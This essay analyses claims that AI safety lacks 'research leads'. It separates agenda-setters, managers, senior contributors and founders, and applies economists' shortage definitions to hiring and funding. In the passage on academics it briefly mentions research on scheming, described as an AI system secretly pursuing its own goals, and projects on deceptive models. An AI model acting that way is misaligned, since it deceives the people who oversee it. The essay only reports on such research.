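The number of research leads in a field can depend almost entirely on the definition. Suppose a field has 100 experienced researchers, of whom 30 can set agendas, 25 can manage a team, 60 can do senior individual work and 10 can found an organization. These numbers are invented, and they add up to more than 100 because some people can do more than one of these jobs.

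Suppose first that the abilities are independent, so that someone who can set agendas is no more or less likely than anyone else to be able to manage. The share of people with none of the abilities is the product of the shares who lack each one, so the share with at least one is

1 − (0.70 × 0.75 × 0.40 × 0.90) = 0.811.

The share with all four is

0.30 × 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.0045.

The same field of 100 people has 81 research leads if a lead must be able to do at least one of the four jobs, but fewer than one if a lead must be able to do all four. The first number is 180 times the second.

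The abilities probably aren't independent, since someone who can found a research organization is likely to be better than average at some of the other jobs. But whatever the overlap, at least 60 people have at least one of the abilities, because 60 can do senior individual work, and at most 10 have all four, because only 10 can found an organization. So a definition that requires only one of the abilities includes at least six times as many people as a definition that requires all four.

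Now suppose employers and funders have 80 openings.

| Role | People able to do it | Openings | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agenda-setter | 30 | 10 | +20 |
| Team manager | 25 | 40 | −15 |
| Senior individual contributor | 60 | 20 | +40 |
| Organization founder | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the abilities are independent, the field has 81 research leads under the "any" definition for 80 openings, so there seems to be no shortage. But only 25 people can manage and there are 40 management posts, so at least 15 of those posts will stay empty.

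The real gap is slightly larger because the table counts two or three of the 10 potential founders as potential managers too, and each person can take only one job. About 33 people can manage, found an organization or both, but there are 50 openings for managers and founders, so 17 or 18 stay empty. The field can fill all the other posts and still have about 19 experienced researchers left over. Employers would be right to complain that they can't find leads, even as experienced people complained, also correctly, of not finding jobs.

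Having more versatile people doesn't necessarily reduce the shortage. Suppose the number of people who can do each job stays the same, but the abilities overlap as much as possible, so that every founder can manage, every manager can set agendas, and every agenda-setter can do senior individual work. The field now has 10 people who can do every job, instead of fewer than one. But only 30 people can do anything other than senior individual work, and there are 60 openings for agenda-setters, managers and founders. Thirty posts stay empty, compared with 17 or 18 before, because the same few people are now counted under several jobs.

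The "all" definition misleads in the other direction. Suppose 10 small groups each want one person who can do all four jobs. If those abilities are independent of one another, at least nine groups will probably fail to find anyone, which looks like a severe shortage. If each group instead hired four people, one for each job, the field could fill all 40 posts. Much of the apparent shortage would come from how the groups defined the job. Each group would have to pay four salaries, though, and a group with money for only one might need the person who can do everything.

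### Why contrary evidence may not change anyone's mind

Someone who says that the field lacks research leads can answer almost any objection by changing which role they mean. Rohin Shah's report that his team at Google DeepMind had plenty of ideas is some evidence against a shortage of agenda-setters there. They could reply that Anthropic's interpretability team expected a lack of managers to limit its growth. If employers filled their management posts with executive coaches, they could say that coaches can't judge research. Even if the field found enough people who could judge research, it might still need founders.

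Each reply could be true. But a critic would have to show that the field has enough people in all four roles, whereas the defender needs a shortage in only one. Suppose that each role independently has a 50% chance of being in shortage. The chance that at least one is short is then

1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94.

The claim that AI safety lacks "research leads" in this sense is easy to defend because it rules out little. Someone who knew nothing about the field could make it and be right 94% of the time.

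People who argue like this needn't be dishonest. Someone who has spent years seeing good projects fail for lack of senior people may rightly feel sure that something is missing without having had to decide what to call it. The field's needs also change, and it would be unreasonable to expect Kidd to give the same answer in 2026 as in 2023, before he had interviewed dozens of employers.

His emphasis has shifted. In a 2025 post he argued that the field undervalued founders, and he lists a podcast from January 30, 2026 under the title "Why AI Safety Needs Founders". He also lists an appearance two days later on Into AI Safety, whose host introduced the "amplifier archetype" as the opportunity most people in field-building were missing. These claims don't contradict each other, since the field could lack both founders and Amplifiers, and podcast titles and introductions are a poor guide to what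 a guest thinks is most important. Both terms are more specific than "research leads", though, so evidence about founders could count against a claim about founders.

A shift between roles does more damage when the evidence is about one role and the money goes to another. Suppose a funder sees that the invented field has 15 more management posts than managers, hears that it needs research leads, and pays for a mentorship program. Three years later, 10 more people can set research agendas. The funder can truthfully report that the program produced 10 research leads, but if none of them can manage a team, the field still has at least 15 empty management posts.

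## Disputes in which the two sides mean different people

In his 2023 memo, Kidd used "research leads" for several roles in turn. When two people argue, each can use a term consistently but mean a different kind of person by it. They may then keep disagreeing even though both their statements are true.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), offers a test for whether a dispute is only about words. He starts with a puzzle from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the tree is always between them. Does the man go around the squirrel? He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he never gets behind it. People who answer differently can agree about every movement the man and the squirrel made and disagree only about what "go around" means.

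Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about the meaning of a word. His test, the method of elimination, has three steps:

1. Forbid both sides to use the disputed word.
2. Look for something they still disagree about in the words that remain. Settling it should help to settle the original dispute.
3. If they find something, the dispute was at least partly about the world, and they can argue about the new statement instead. If they find nothing, the dispute was probably only about the word.

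The two sides can test a dispute by restating it without the disputed word. People arguing about whether a man is a murderer will usually still disagree about what he did, while people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to argue about. If the new statement contains another doubtful word, they can repeat the test on that word. For a question such as "What is a research lead?", Chalmers suggests replacing the term with two numbered terms, one for each side's definition, and asking whether the sides disagree about either.

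The same sentence can start a verbal dispute between two people and a real one between two others. A verbal dispute can also have practical consequences, for example when a contract uses the disputed word. If a funder offers grants to "founders", applicants have a good reason to argue about who counts. Agreement can be verbal too, since two people who both say that the field lacks research leads may not agree about anything else.

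Cohnitz (2020) notes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. Wrongly diagnosing a dispute as verbal therefore does harm, because it ends an argument about something real.

### Whether AI safety undervalues founders

Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders*, a forum post from November 2025, argued that the field gives researchers and prolific writers more status than people who start organizations. Research jobs also often pay better and offer easier access to advisers. Kidd thought this pushed potential founders into research or out of the field. He described the post as "a lot of hot takes" and acknowledged a conflict of interest, since he had helped build an organization.

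Kidd's main figures were growth rates. Applications to mentor at MATS were growing 50% a year, and student applications even faster, but the number of working AI safety researchers was growing only 25% a year. At that rate, the field would grow about sixfold in eight years, and Kidd wanted it to grow 10 to 100 times. Growing tenfold in that time would take about 33% a year, and a hundredfold about 78%.

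Kidd concluded that training programs and founders were the main constraints. As with his later podcast figures, a shortage of managers or money could produce the same gap. In a later version of the post, he changed the growth in mentor applications to 2.2 times a year, gave 1.8 times for students, and left working researchers at 1.25. This widens the gap, but mentor applications now grow faster than student applications.

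MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. If many of the rejected applicants could supervise well, the field has more supervisors than employers say. If MATS rejected them because they couldn't, the growth of 2.2 times a year is mostly in applications from unsuitable people. In either case, we learn little about founders.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, replied that he was "not fully sure what you mean by founders". His central examples were the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. Kidd answered by listing more than a dozen organizations that were not leading AI companies, including Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research, BlueDot and MATS.

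Habryka thinks that supplying talent to many of the big AI organizations does harm, so he would have reason to worry about a call for more people like their founders. Kidd wasn't calling for that. Without using the word "founder", they can ask whether more people should start organizations such as Redwood and METR. Kidd thinks so, and Habryka wrote that "many more people" should found organizations, though he found Kidd's arguments weak.

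They still disagreed about why new organizations are useful. Habryka pointed out that anyone who only wants the field to grow could join a large existing organization and help it recruit. Kidd thought a great founder would do more by starting a research organization or training program. This is a real disagreement, and it depends partly on whether existing organizations have managers for the people they recruit.

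Another commenter thought founders should work on problems everyone else is neglecting instead of starting "the 5th evals company", meaning another organization that tests AI models. Kidd replied that three or four decent-sized organizations were very few for testing large models that keep changing, and that a second METR or Apollo could be useful. The commenter wanted founders who also set research agendas. Kidd's founders would need less originality because a second METR could start with METR's agenda, so he would probably find more of them.

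Kidd also said that about 10% of MATS alumni had "founded something". This figure may overstate the supply of organization founders, because "something" could be a research institute with paid staff or a project that one person runs in the evenings. Only the first would relieve a shortage of organization founders in the sense used here.

### Whether researchers should run research organizations

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research told Kidd that he couldn't see a clear line between founders and people who do intellectual work. A chief executive has to understand the field and predict where it is going. When an organization's main product is research, Shlegeris said, it makes sense for its head to spend a lot of time thinking about it. He compared this to Elon Musk knowing a lot about rockets.

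Kidd agreed that researchers should generally lead research startups. Shlegeris asked whether his complaint was about founders of research organizations or founders of organizations that do something else. Kidd said he meant the second group, whose organizations do work such as training, advocacy or building products. Their apparent disagreement about research organizations then mostly disappeared. Shlegeris also supported part of Kidd's argument, saying that MATS had more trouble hiring than he would like because people undervalue work that helps others contribute.

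Neel Nanda's disagreement with Kidd is harder to resolve. Nanda thinks founding an organization in AI safety is very difficult and generally recommends it only to people with some experience in the field. A founder constantly has to judge what is best, usually without a mentor, and may never get clear feedback after judging badly. He holds this view most strongly about research organizations, but also applies it to training and other field-building. He would accept a founder without that experience if a co-founder had it.

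Kidd answered that people learn founding best by doing it. He gave the example of Nanda, who he said had little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him and became one of the field's most effective mentors. This is good evidence that MATS can do well by taking on an inexperienced supervisor, but weak evidence that an inexperienced person can found a program, because Nanda joined one that already had money, staff and applicants.

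Other commenters looked for a counterexample. One asked whether Apollo Research had anyone highly experienced at the start. Another named its chief operating officer, who joined soon afterward, and a third objected that his experience didn't seem to be in AI safety. "Experienced" was ambiguous too, since Nanda meant experience in the field, while the person defending Apollo may have meant management experience.

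Apart from their different terminology, Kidd and Nanda agree that strong researchers should start research organizations. They disagree about whether someone new to AI safety can start a good training program or advocacy group. Nanda thinks such field-building is somewhat less risky but still requires strong connections and a sense of what will work. Kidd suspects that the bar for founders "might be surprisingly low", although he concedes that people with field-building experience started the best ones he knows of.

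Habryka wants researchers in charge of training programs as well. He said the biggest problem at MATS was that almost nobody on its staff was a great researcher, which made the program harder to steer. He also blamed poor community building at Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder, on a lack of strategic understanding. Kidd pointed out that Open Philanthropy had several strong researchers whose work informed its grants. If both are right, employing good researchers isn't enough to prevent the problem, though putting them in charge of the relevant program might help.

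One commenter gave a better reason to prefer researchers. An ordinary startup eventually learns from customers whether its product is good. An AI safety nonprofit gets its feedback mainly from funders, AI companies and a small social circle, so a founder without independent judgment may build whatever those people like. The commenter preferred "reluctant founders", researchers who start an organization because they see work that needs doing and can't do it all themselves.

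This argument is about judgment, which a founder could also get from a co-founder or an early hire, so it supports having an agenda-setter with real power in the organization more than it supports making that person raise the money. The argument also depends on what funders reward. If they mostly reward work like what they already support, even a reluctant founder may have to adapt the agenda to get a second grant.

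### Whether fast growth lowers quality

Kidd wrote that he didn't really understand the worry about growing too fast, because programs can attract many people and then select the best. Habryka replied that some rejected people stay around, feel that the field owes them a place, and learn to imitate whatever the selectors look for, which makes every later selection less reliable. He compared this to the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and inflate grades.

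Kidd had seen little such pressure from applicants. He reported that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). Habryka answered that his argument implied a falling acceptance rate, since more people were competing for each place. He was right that the rate can't settle the question, because a program that rejects 96% of its applicants can still choose the wrong people.

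They also disagreed about the people MATS had accepted. Habryka found it "very very obvious" that the median participant had got worse over the previous few cohorts. He said half the participants couldn't explain at the end of the program why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd called that claim incorrect and said mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had all improved.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "quality". Habryka allows that recent participants may be better at machine learning. Kidd says they probably spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than participants did three years earlier, which he thinks is good. Habryka attributes the rising ratings to more mentors now caring mainly about whether someone can carry out research, and Kidd called this account "basically correct".

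Kidd was describing a better supply of research contributors, some of whom will become senior individual contributors. Habryka was worried about the supply of people who could set an agenda or run an organization. MATS could be getting better at producing the first group while getting worse at producing the second.

The median can also fall while the number of strong people rises. Suppose a cohort grows from 30 people to 100, and the share who understand the strategic arguments well falls from 60% to 30%. The typical participant used to understand them well and now doesn't, as Habryka fears, but the program now produces 30 people who do, instead of 18. Similarly, Kidd said that Connectors' share of the cohort seemed to have fallen while their number had generally risen.

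A participant in both the fourth and eighth cohorts thought quality had gone down slightly. The fourth had more very impressive people, but also more very incompetent ones. Some members of the eighth had hardly thought about the risk to human survival, though most were very concerned about it. This is one person's impression, but it is consistent with the program having become more reliable at choosing competent researchers and less likely to attract unusual ones.

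The two sides still disagree about whether the number of strong people matters more than how concentrated they are. One commenter argued that people develop by talking to good peers, so a crowd of weaker newcomers at local groups could hold back the people a later program would want. Another noted that investment banks and trading firms select from huge numbers of ambitious applicants and seem to manage. However, a trading firm finds out fairly soon whether a new trader makes money, while a bad choice of AI safety researcher may go unnoticed for years.

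Growth can also move people in a harmful direction. A commenter who had helped MIRI recruit from 2018 to 2020 said their clearest effect was on a person with no interest in AI safety, who quit their job and then went to OpenAI to make its models more capable. Kidd estimated that only about 2% of MATS alumni did that kind of work at leading AI companies. Another commenter, Cleo, argued that founders should avoid risk because a bad AI safety organization can do as much harm as a good one does good. Kidd thought serious harm was unlikely unless someone started another leading AI company or a toxic advocacy group, a disagreement that defining "founder" would not resolve.

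### Whether people or money are scarce

One commenter on Kidd's post described AI safety as funding constrained, while Kidd wrote that there was "plenty of funding". An earlier version of the argument shows how both could be right.

In 2023 John Wentworth, a grant-funded alignment researcher, wrote that grantmakers had become short of money within a month or two. For years, they had told him they had money left over after funding every project they found promising. Now he had heard that one recent grant round received far more promising applications than it could fund, and that the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for his own work, couldn't afford all the grants it wanted to make. He warned that this was mostly word of mouth.

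Around the same time, a researcher who had spent a year and a half at FAR.AI argued in a forum comment that the field's biggest bottleneck was a shortage of senior researchers. Many junior people had completed short courses and programs, but too few organizations existed to employ them. The commenter attributed this to a lack of people with the experience, research taste and agenda to start one. By default, everyone else got a grant and worked alone, usually with little supervision.

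Wentworth was talking about grant applicants, many of them individuals seeking money for their own research or training, while the commenter was talking about people who could employ those individuals. When someone brought up money, the commenter replied that they hadn't meant to claim anything about funding. The two positions don't conflict when stated without the word "bottleneck".

Suppose a funder has $6 million a year. A hundred individual researchers meet its standards and want $100,000 each, and two founders want $1 million each to start organizations that would employ four researchers apiece. The funder prefers founders, so it pays for both and spends the remaining $4 million on 40 individuals. It is short of money, because it has to reject 60 researchers it would like to fund. It is also short of founders, because it would fund four more with the money that now goes to individuals.

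If a donor doubles the budget to $12 million, the funder can pay all 100 individuals but still has only two founders. If four more founders appear instead, the original $6 million pays for six organizations with 24 researchers, leaving nothing for individuals. The two shortages need different remedies, and relieving one could make the other feel worse to the people affected.

People can still disagree about who is "fundable", because that depends on the funder's standards. The FAR.AI researcher was skeptical that most people could do good research without supervision. A funder that shared that view would reject many of the 100 individuals even if it had the money, and would then say that it lacked good applicants. Someone replied that Einstein did his best work outside a university research group. That is true, but Einstein was exceptional, so his example doesn't much help a funder choose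 among applicants it doesn't know.

Another respondent guessed that the best junior researchers would be ready to lead teams after a year or two of research on their own. Gleave and colleagues think people typically take about five years to learn to develop a good agenda. Both could be right, since someone might be able to supervise a small team long before they can choose its direction.

By early 2025, Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, was describing a third problem. Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants there, said that a lack of grantmakers had limited its spending over the previous year or two. But when his team looked for the opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund.

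Money has since become much less scarce for funders. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. The forecast covers all causes, so AI safety would get only part of the money. Redwood Research already runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

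Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. He had recently left Coefficient Giving after two and a half years as a grantmaker. Together these people direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and he expects the total to pass $1 billion soon. If their number stayed the same, each would then direct about $17 million to $33 million a year. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that with so few grantmakers, much of the new money could take years to spend. 80,000 Hours gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

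A grantmaker holds none of the four roles. Someone who hears in 2026 that AI safety has plenty of money but too few people might train more research leads when the shortage is of grantmakers. The two shortages are connected, though, because part of a grantmaker's job is to find founders and persuade them to start something. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's website also carried *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

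Applicants describe a different situation. In December 2026, Garg wrote in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* of spending several months applying for short research assistant jobs in AI safety, "mostly unsuccessfully, so far". This is only one applicant's experience, but it fits what employers told MATS about having plenty of talented junior candidates. A funder with too much money and an applicant with no job can both be right if there are too few founders and managers to use that money to hire people.

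Some potential agenda-setters may also find it hard to get money even in a well-funded field. *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026) argued that jobs and funding favor unambitious research, and praised people who had taken risks on ambitious directions that hadn't worked out. Shlegeris asked which directions Braun meant. He was glad that the Alignment Research Center had pursued its theoretical work, but thought that interpretability had probably been bad for the field because it occupied people who could have done something better. Both could support ambitious research in general and still fund different people.

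The money could also disappear again. For *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked roughly five knowledgeable people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One cited an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Anthropic had gone public by the time Chen published the answers in late November, but he suspects several of the field's largest donors still have much of their wealth in AI. A crash would be particularly hard on founders, who need several years of funding to build an organization, while an individual with a one-year grant could at least finish the year.

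### Whether outside academics count as available leads

A computer science professor may have directed a research group for 15 years and supervised dozens of students. If AI safety lacks people who can do that, universities seem an obvious place to recruit them. Transformer's late-2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes why the field often doesn't recruit there, and why some academics wouldn't join.

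People in AI safety have practical reasons to prefer those they know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that he has to vet a stranger from the internet, while someone he knows is "just so much easier". Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that even the fastest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Universities also have less computing power than companies, and many academics believe they need to work in industry to study the best models.

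Some organizations also need a leader who cares about the same risks they do. A professor who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely might gradually turn a project on deceptive models into something easier to publish. If the agenda exists only because of the risk of catastrophe, the organization could lose its purpose without anyone doing bad research.

The academics' side is also plausible. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". But safety has since become popular with students, and according to Naomi Saphra of Harvard, academia is "not hurting for students". Some researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore academic venues and rediscover existing methods. An experienced professor could have saved those newcomers months by telling them that the work already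 existed, even if the professor had no opinion about superintelligence.

Chalmers's numbered terms can separate the two meanings. Here, a lead₁ is someone who has directed a research group and supervised its members, and a lead₂ is a lead₁ who also has an agenda for reducing catastrophic risk and is ready to join an AI safety organization. Both sides could agree that universities contain many lead₁s and few lead₂s. The claim that the field has run out of leads is then false if "lead" means lead₁ and possibly true if it means lead₂.

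"Available" also has two meanings. An AI safety nonprofit may count a professor as unavailable because she won't leave her university, even though she can supervise five students on AI safety projects there. A count of people willing to change jobs would leave out that supervision. Such a count would be reasonable for an employer who needs a manager next month, but not for a funder trying to increase the field's total capacity for supervision.

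One remaining question is whether someone must worry about catastrophe to lead useful work on preventing it. It also came up in the comments on Kidd's post. One commenter, who had mentored at MATS, cared less about whether technical researchers worried about the risk than about whether they wanted to understand deeply how intelligence works. Habryka felt "very doomy" about recruiting people who didn't seem to care, but he was thinking of people he might hire at his own organization. He felt much less strongly when considering the field as a whole, and said he could get excited about a program that aimed at deep understanding.

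Whether a professor is ready to be a research lead probably depends on the role. Concern about catastrophe matters much more for setting an agenda than for supervising experiments, so a professor could be ready to supervise immediately but still need a year of reading before choosing a group's direction. Organizations that want one person to do both may reject the professor and then report a shortage of supervisors.

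The two sides also disagree about whether knowing someone is good evidence of ability or just an easy way to choose. Knowing someone can show how they behave when an experiment fails, which a CV can't. But if everyone in a small community agrees about what matters, the person who seems safest to hire may be the one least likely to notice a mistake they all share. Transformer quotes researchers who warn of such groupthink in work on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, so its criticism of the field's close ties is somewhat awkward for its funder.

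Some programs now let employers see an outsider's work before offering a permanent job. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists an Anthropic Residency that pays established technical leaders for six weeks to six months of research, and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. If most of these outsiders do well, employers who counted only people they knew have underestimated the supply of senior individual contributors and supervisors.

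## Stating a shortage claim so that it can be tested

Whether a professor counts as an available research lead depends on the job, the pay and the hiring standard. Economists faced the same problem in the 1950s, when American employers complained that they couldn't find enough engineers and scientists. Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958) asked in *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers* whether there was a shortage and, if so, in what sense. An employer who can't fill a post can usually offer more money, so it isn't obvious why a shortage would last.

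### How economists define a shortage

*Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (Arrow and Capron, 1959) argues that a shortage can persist because pay takes time to adjust. Long-term contracts hold pay in place, and employers are slow to learn what others are offering. If demand keeps growing in the meantime, pay keeps rising but never catches up. Arrow and Capron called this a dynamic shortage. It can be recognized by jobs that stay vacant at the salaries employers currently pay similar people.

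Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out the mathematics for many connected job markets. The version for a single market is simple. Let *X* be the number of unfilled posts, and suppose employers raise pay by *k* dollars a year for each one. Every extra dollar of pay closes *r* posts, because it attracts some workers and persuades some employers to do without. Growing demand adds *e* posts a year. The shortage then changes each year by *e* − *r* × *k* × *X*, and it settles where

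*X* = *e* / (*r* × *k*).

Suppose demand for team managers grows by 10 posts a year, each $10,000 rise in pay reduces the shortage by five posts, and employers raise pay by $1,000 a year for every unfilled post. The shortage grows until it levels off near 20 posts, with pay rising by $20,000 a year. If employers instead raise pay by $2,000 a year for every unfilled post, the shortage levels off near 10 posts, with pay rising at the same rate. A field growing as quickly as AI safety could have a shortage like this for years, even if employers eventually filled every post.

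*Occupational Labor Shortages* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) defines a shortage as a sustained period in which employers want more workers than are available and willing to work for the pay and conditions on offer "at a particular place and point in time". This definition is broad enough to include shortages with causes other than rising demand.

Many complaints about shortages don't meet either definition. Arrow and Capron noticed that people who said the country lacked engineers often meant that it ought to employ more of them. They called this "a shortage of demand for scientists and engineers", since nobody had offered to pay for the extra ones. MATS made this kind of claim when it suggested that more agenda-setters might help the field, even while employers mostly wanted experimentalists. The claim may well be right, but counting vacancies can't support or refute it, because it depends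 on which research would reduce risk. Anyone who believes it should first persuade funders to pay for the posts.

Employers who can't or won't pay the market rate also complain of shortages. Folk (1968), in *The Shortage of Scientists and Engineers*, calls this a "controlled price" shortage, one of eight popular meanings of the word. American public schools paid all teachers on one scale, so they couldn't raise mathematics teachers' pay when industry offered more, and unqualified people taught many of the classes. An AI safety nonprofit with a fixed pay scale could have the same problem competing with AI companies. Training more people would help it only if some of them were willing to work for less than the market rate.

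### Shortage and surplus at the same time

The argument about engineers was still going on in the early 2010s. A council advising the US president was calling for about a million more professionals in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) over a decade, while other experts pointed to graduates who couldn't find work in those fields. In *STEM crisis or STEM surplus?*, Xue and Larson (2015) concluded that there were shortages in some STEM jobs and surpluses in others.

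"STEM Crisis or STEM Surplus? Yes and Yes" separates jobs by subject, degree level and type of employer (university, private company or government). Universities had far too many applicants. At 2012 rates, a typical engineering professor would produce 6.9 new PhDs over a career, so if the number of professors stayed constant, only about 14% of those graduates could become professors. Officials at the US Department of Defense almost unanimously denied that there was a general crisis, but 800 funded posts for systems engineers and other specialists had been open for at least 90 days.

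The unemployment rate for electrical engineers jumped to 6.5% in early 2013, yet recruiters for government work had trouble hiring them, especially those with doctorates. Xue and Larson think this was probably because the jobs required US citizenship. AI safety organizations that will only hire a research lead who worries about catastrophe impose a similar restriction. Either requirement can be justified, but it can also leave few eligible candidates in a large supply of people.

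Xue and Larson compare the job market to taxi ranks. Taxis may be waiting for passengers at the airport while passengers wait for taxis outside a hotel, and a citywide count of taxis and passengers would miss both queues. Their evidence for particular jobs is uneven, since they spoke to only 18 recruiters and relied partly on newspaper reports. But the contrast between universities and employers of software developers also appears in national employment figures.

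How finely to divide a field depends on whether people can do each other's jobs. Barnow and colleagues note that a new toolmaker may be a poor substitute for one with years of experience, so experienced toolmakers can be scarce even when toolmakers as a whole aren't. By this rule, AI safety needs separate counts for each of the four roles, and perhaps for the different jobs called "research manager".

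### What to name in the claim

A testable shortage claim should specify the role, the kind of employer, the pay, the hiring standard, the period, and a result that would refute the claim. The need for the first two follows from the STEM comparison. The other four are easy to leave out.

Pay matters because an employer can be unable to hire at one salary and also have good reasons not to offer a higher one. Suppose a nonprofit pays 10 researchers $200,000 each and could attract an eleventh for $220,000. If it has to give everyone the same raise, the new researcher costs it $420,000 a year. It might sensibly leave the post empty and still say that it can't find anyone. Barnow and colleagues describe the extreme case, a market with only one employer, and cite a textbook's description of the shortage there as "more apparent than real".

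An employer can create a shortage by raising its hiring standard or hide one by lowering it. Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013), in *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?*, observe that several occupations with persistently tight job markets have raised their entry requirements or are considering it. New pharmacists, for example, now need a doctorate. Folk warns that an organization paying below the market rate can keep filling its posts while the quality of its staff slowly declines. Its vacancy figures wouldn't show a shortage. A standard such as "has supervised three researchers for a year" is crude, but a second person can check it, unlike "excellent".

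The choice of period can reverse the answer. The economists David Blank and George Stigler found that engineers' pay had mostly fallen relative to other people's from 1929 to the mid-1950s, and saw no sign of a shortage. But engineers' relative pay had begun to rise around the time of the Korean War, when employers also began to complain. Folk judges that Blank and Stigler "simply published too soon".

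A shortage can also end before the people trained to relieve it enter the job market. *Introduction to "U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy"* (Freeman and Salzman, 2018) describes how oil companies raised starting pay for petroleum engineers early this century. By 2015, universities were producing five times as many petroleum engineering graduates as a decade earlier. That was more than the industry was hiring, and oil prices were falling. A student who starts a five-year PhD in 2026 because of a shortage will be looking for a job in 2031, when AI may be doing much of the work that there were too few people to do.

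A claim about present hiring and a claim about hiring in five years need separate evidence, because employment forecasts can be badly wrong. *Is There Really a STEM Workforce Shortage?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, compares official US projections for computer and mathematical jobs with what happened. The growth projected for 2000 to 2010 was more than three times the actual growth, and the next projection was less than half the actual growth.

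Anyone claiming a shortage needs to state what result would refute the claim before doing the count. Barnow and colleagues admit that there is no precise line between a shortage and a tight market, so any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, and someone who sets it after the count can pick one that gives the answer they want. The threshold also needs a sensible baseline. In 2012 Microsoft's Brad Smith argued that 3.4% unemployment in computer jobs proved a shortage, because full employment normally means about 4%. But that figure was for the whole economy, and the normal rate for computer jobs was closer to 2%, so 3.4% suggested that too many people were looking for work.

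### Evidence on team managers

Köllő, Nagy and Tóth report in *How to Define Labour Shortage* that more than 80% of industrial companies in Hungary complained of a shortage, while the share of posts they reported as vacant was barely 2%. Some of the companies complaining paid less than the market rate, so complaints can overstate a shortage. Others had real difficulty but never created the posts because they expected no suitable applicants, which means vacancies can understate it.

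Employers' actions are often better evidence of a shortage than what they say in interviews. In a real shortage, Barnow and colleagues expect employers to recruit more widely, raise pay, train people, relax their requirements or turn down work. An organization that has promoted two researchers to management and paid for their training probably needs managers, while one that has complained for two years without trying anything may have a less urgent problem.

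For management posts, the natural measure is how long employers take to fill them, but a list of open posts overrepresents those that are slow to fill. Suppose employers open 10 management posts a month, of which nine take one month to fill and the tenth takes 11 months. On any given day 20 posts are open, and 11 of them are posts that take 11 months to fill. Someone looking at a job board would conclude that most management posts are very hard to fill, even though employers fill 90% of them within a month. A better method is to follow every post that employers open in a particular quarter, including those they later withdraw.

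A search may also take a long time because the employer hires slowly. If a candidate needs eight months to get through eight interview stages, the post stays empty that long however many good managers apply. Employers could separate the days they spent waiting for a suitable applicant from the days they spent deciding, since only the waiting suggests a shortage.

Time to fill misses organizations that never advertise for a manager, so a second measure is the number of juniors organizations turn away for lack of supervision. The count should include only juniors who met the hiring standard and whose salary the organization could pay. It should count people rather than rejections, since 10 employers may turn away the same applicant.

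An organization may also say "We don't have anyone to supervise you" as a kind way to reject somebody. To check whether a lack of supervisors is what prevents hiring, it could keep a list of the juniors it would hire if it had another supervisor, and see whether they get offers when a new supervisor arrives. If the new supervisor has free time but nobody on the list, and nobody equally good, gets an offer, a lack of supervision wasn't what prevented the hiring. A headcount limit could also prevent offers, so the organization should record whether it had one.

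### Evidence on senior individual contributors

Ordinary hiring data is more useful for testing a claimed shortage of senior individual contributors than one of agenda-setters, because employers advertise for senior individual contributors more often. *Is There Really a STEM Workforce Shortage?* treats pay growth as the most direct measure of a shortage, and also suggests checking how long jobs stay unfilled, how many people accept offers, and whether employers pay signing bonuses.

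High pay alone is weak evidence of a shortage. METR's offers of up to $503,000 may mean only that its staff could earn as much elsewhere. Growth in pay is more informative, but in Arrow's model of connected markets, rising demand for one kind of worker eventually raises pay for all others who could do similar work, usually even where demand hasn't changed. If AI companies need more engineers to build products, safety teams will have to pay more too. A fair test compares pay in safety jobs with pay for similar machine learning jobs elsewhere.

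Pay and vacancy data are most useful together. If posts stay empty while relative pay rises, the pattern fits Arrow and Capron's dynamic shortage. If posts stay empty while pay is flat, employers may be unable or unwilling to pay the market rate, or they may be too slow or too selective in hiring. If employers fill posts quickly without raising pay faster than other employers, there is probably no shortage, even if they report one in interviews.

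Declined offers can exaggerate a shortage because employers often want the same few people. Suppose 30 posts are open and the 10 best-known candidates get three offers each. They have to decline 20 of the 30 offers. That two-thirds rate is the same whether 20 other people meet the hiring standard and can fill the remaining posts in a second round, or nobody else meets it and 20 posts stay empty.

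It would help to know where the people who declined went. If most took other AI safety jobs, higher pay at one organization would mainly move people between AI safety organizations. If most stayed at companies outside the field, higher pay might bring new people into it.

### Evidence on agenda-setters and founders

Few organizations advertise for an agenda-setter because, according to Kidd, the good ones already have jobs. A group that lacks one is likely to have researchers with no good project to start, or unspent money because nobody can decide what to spend it on.

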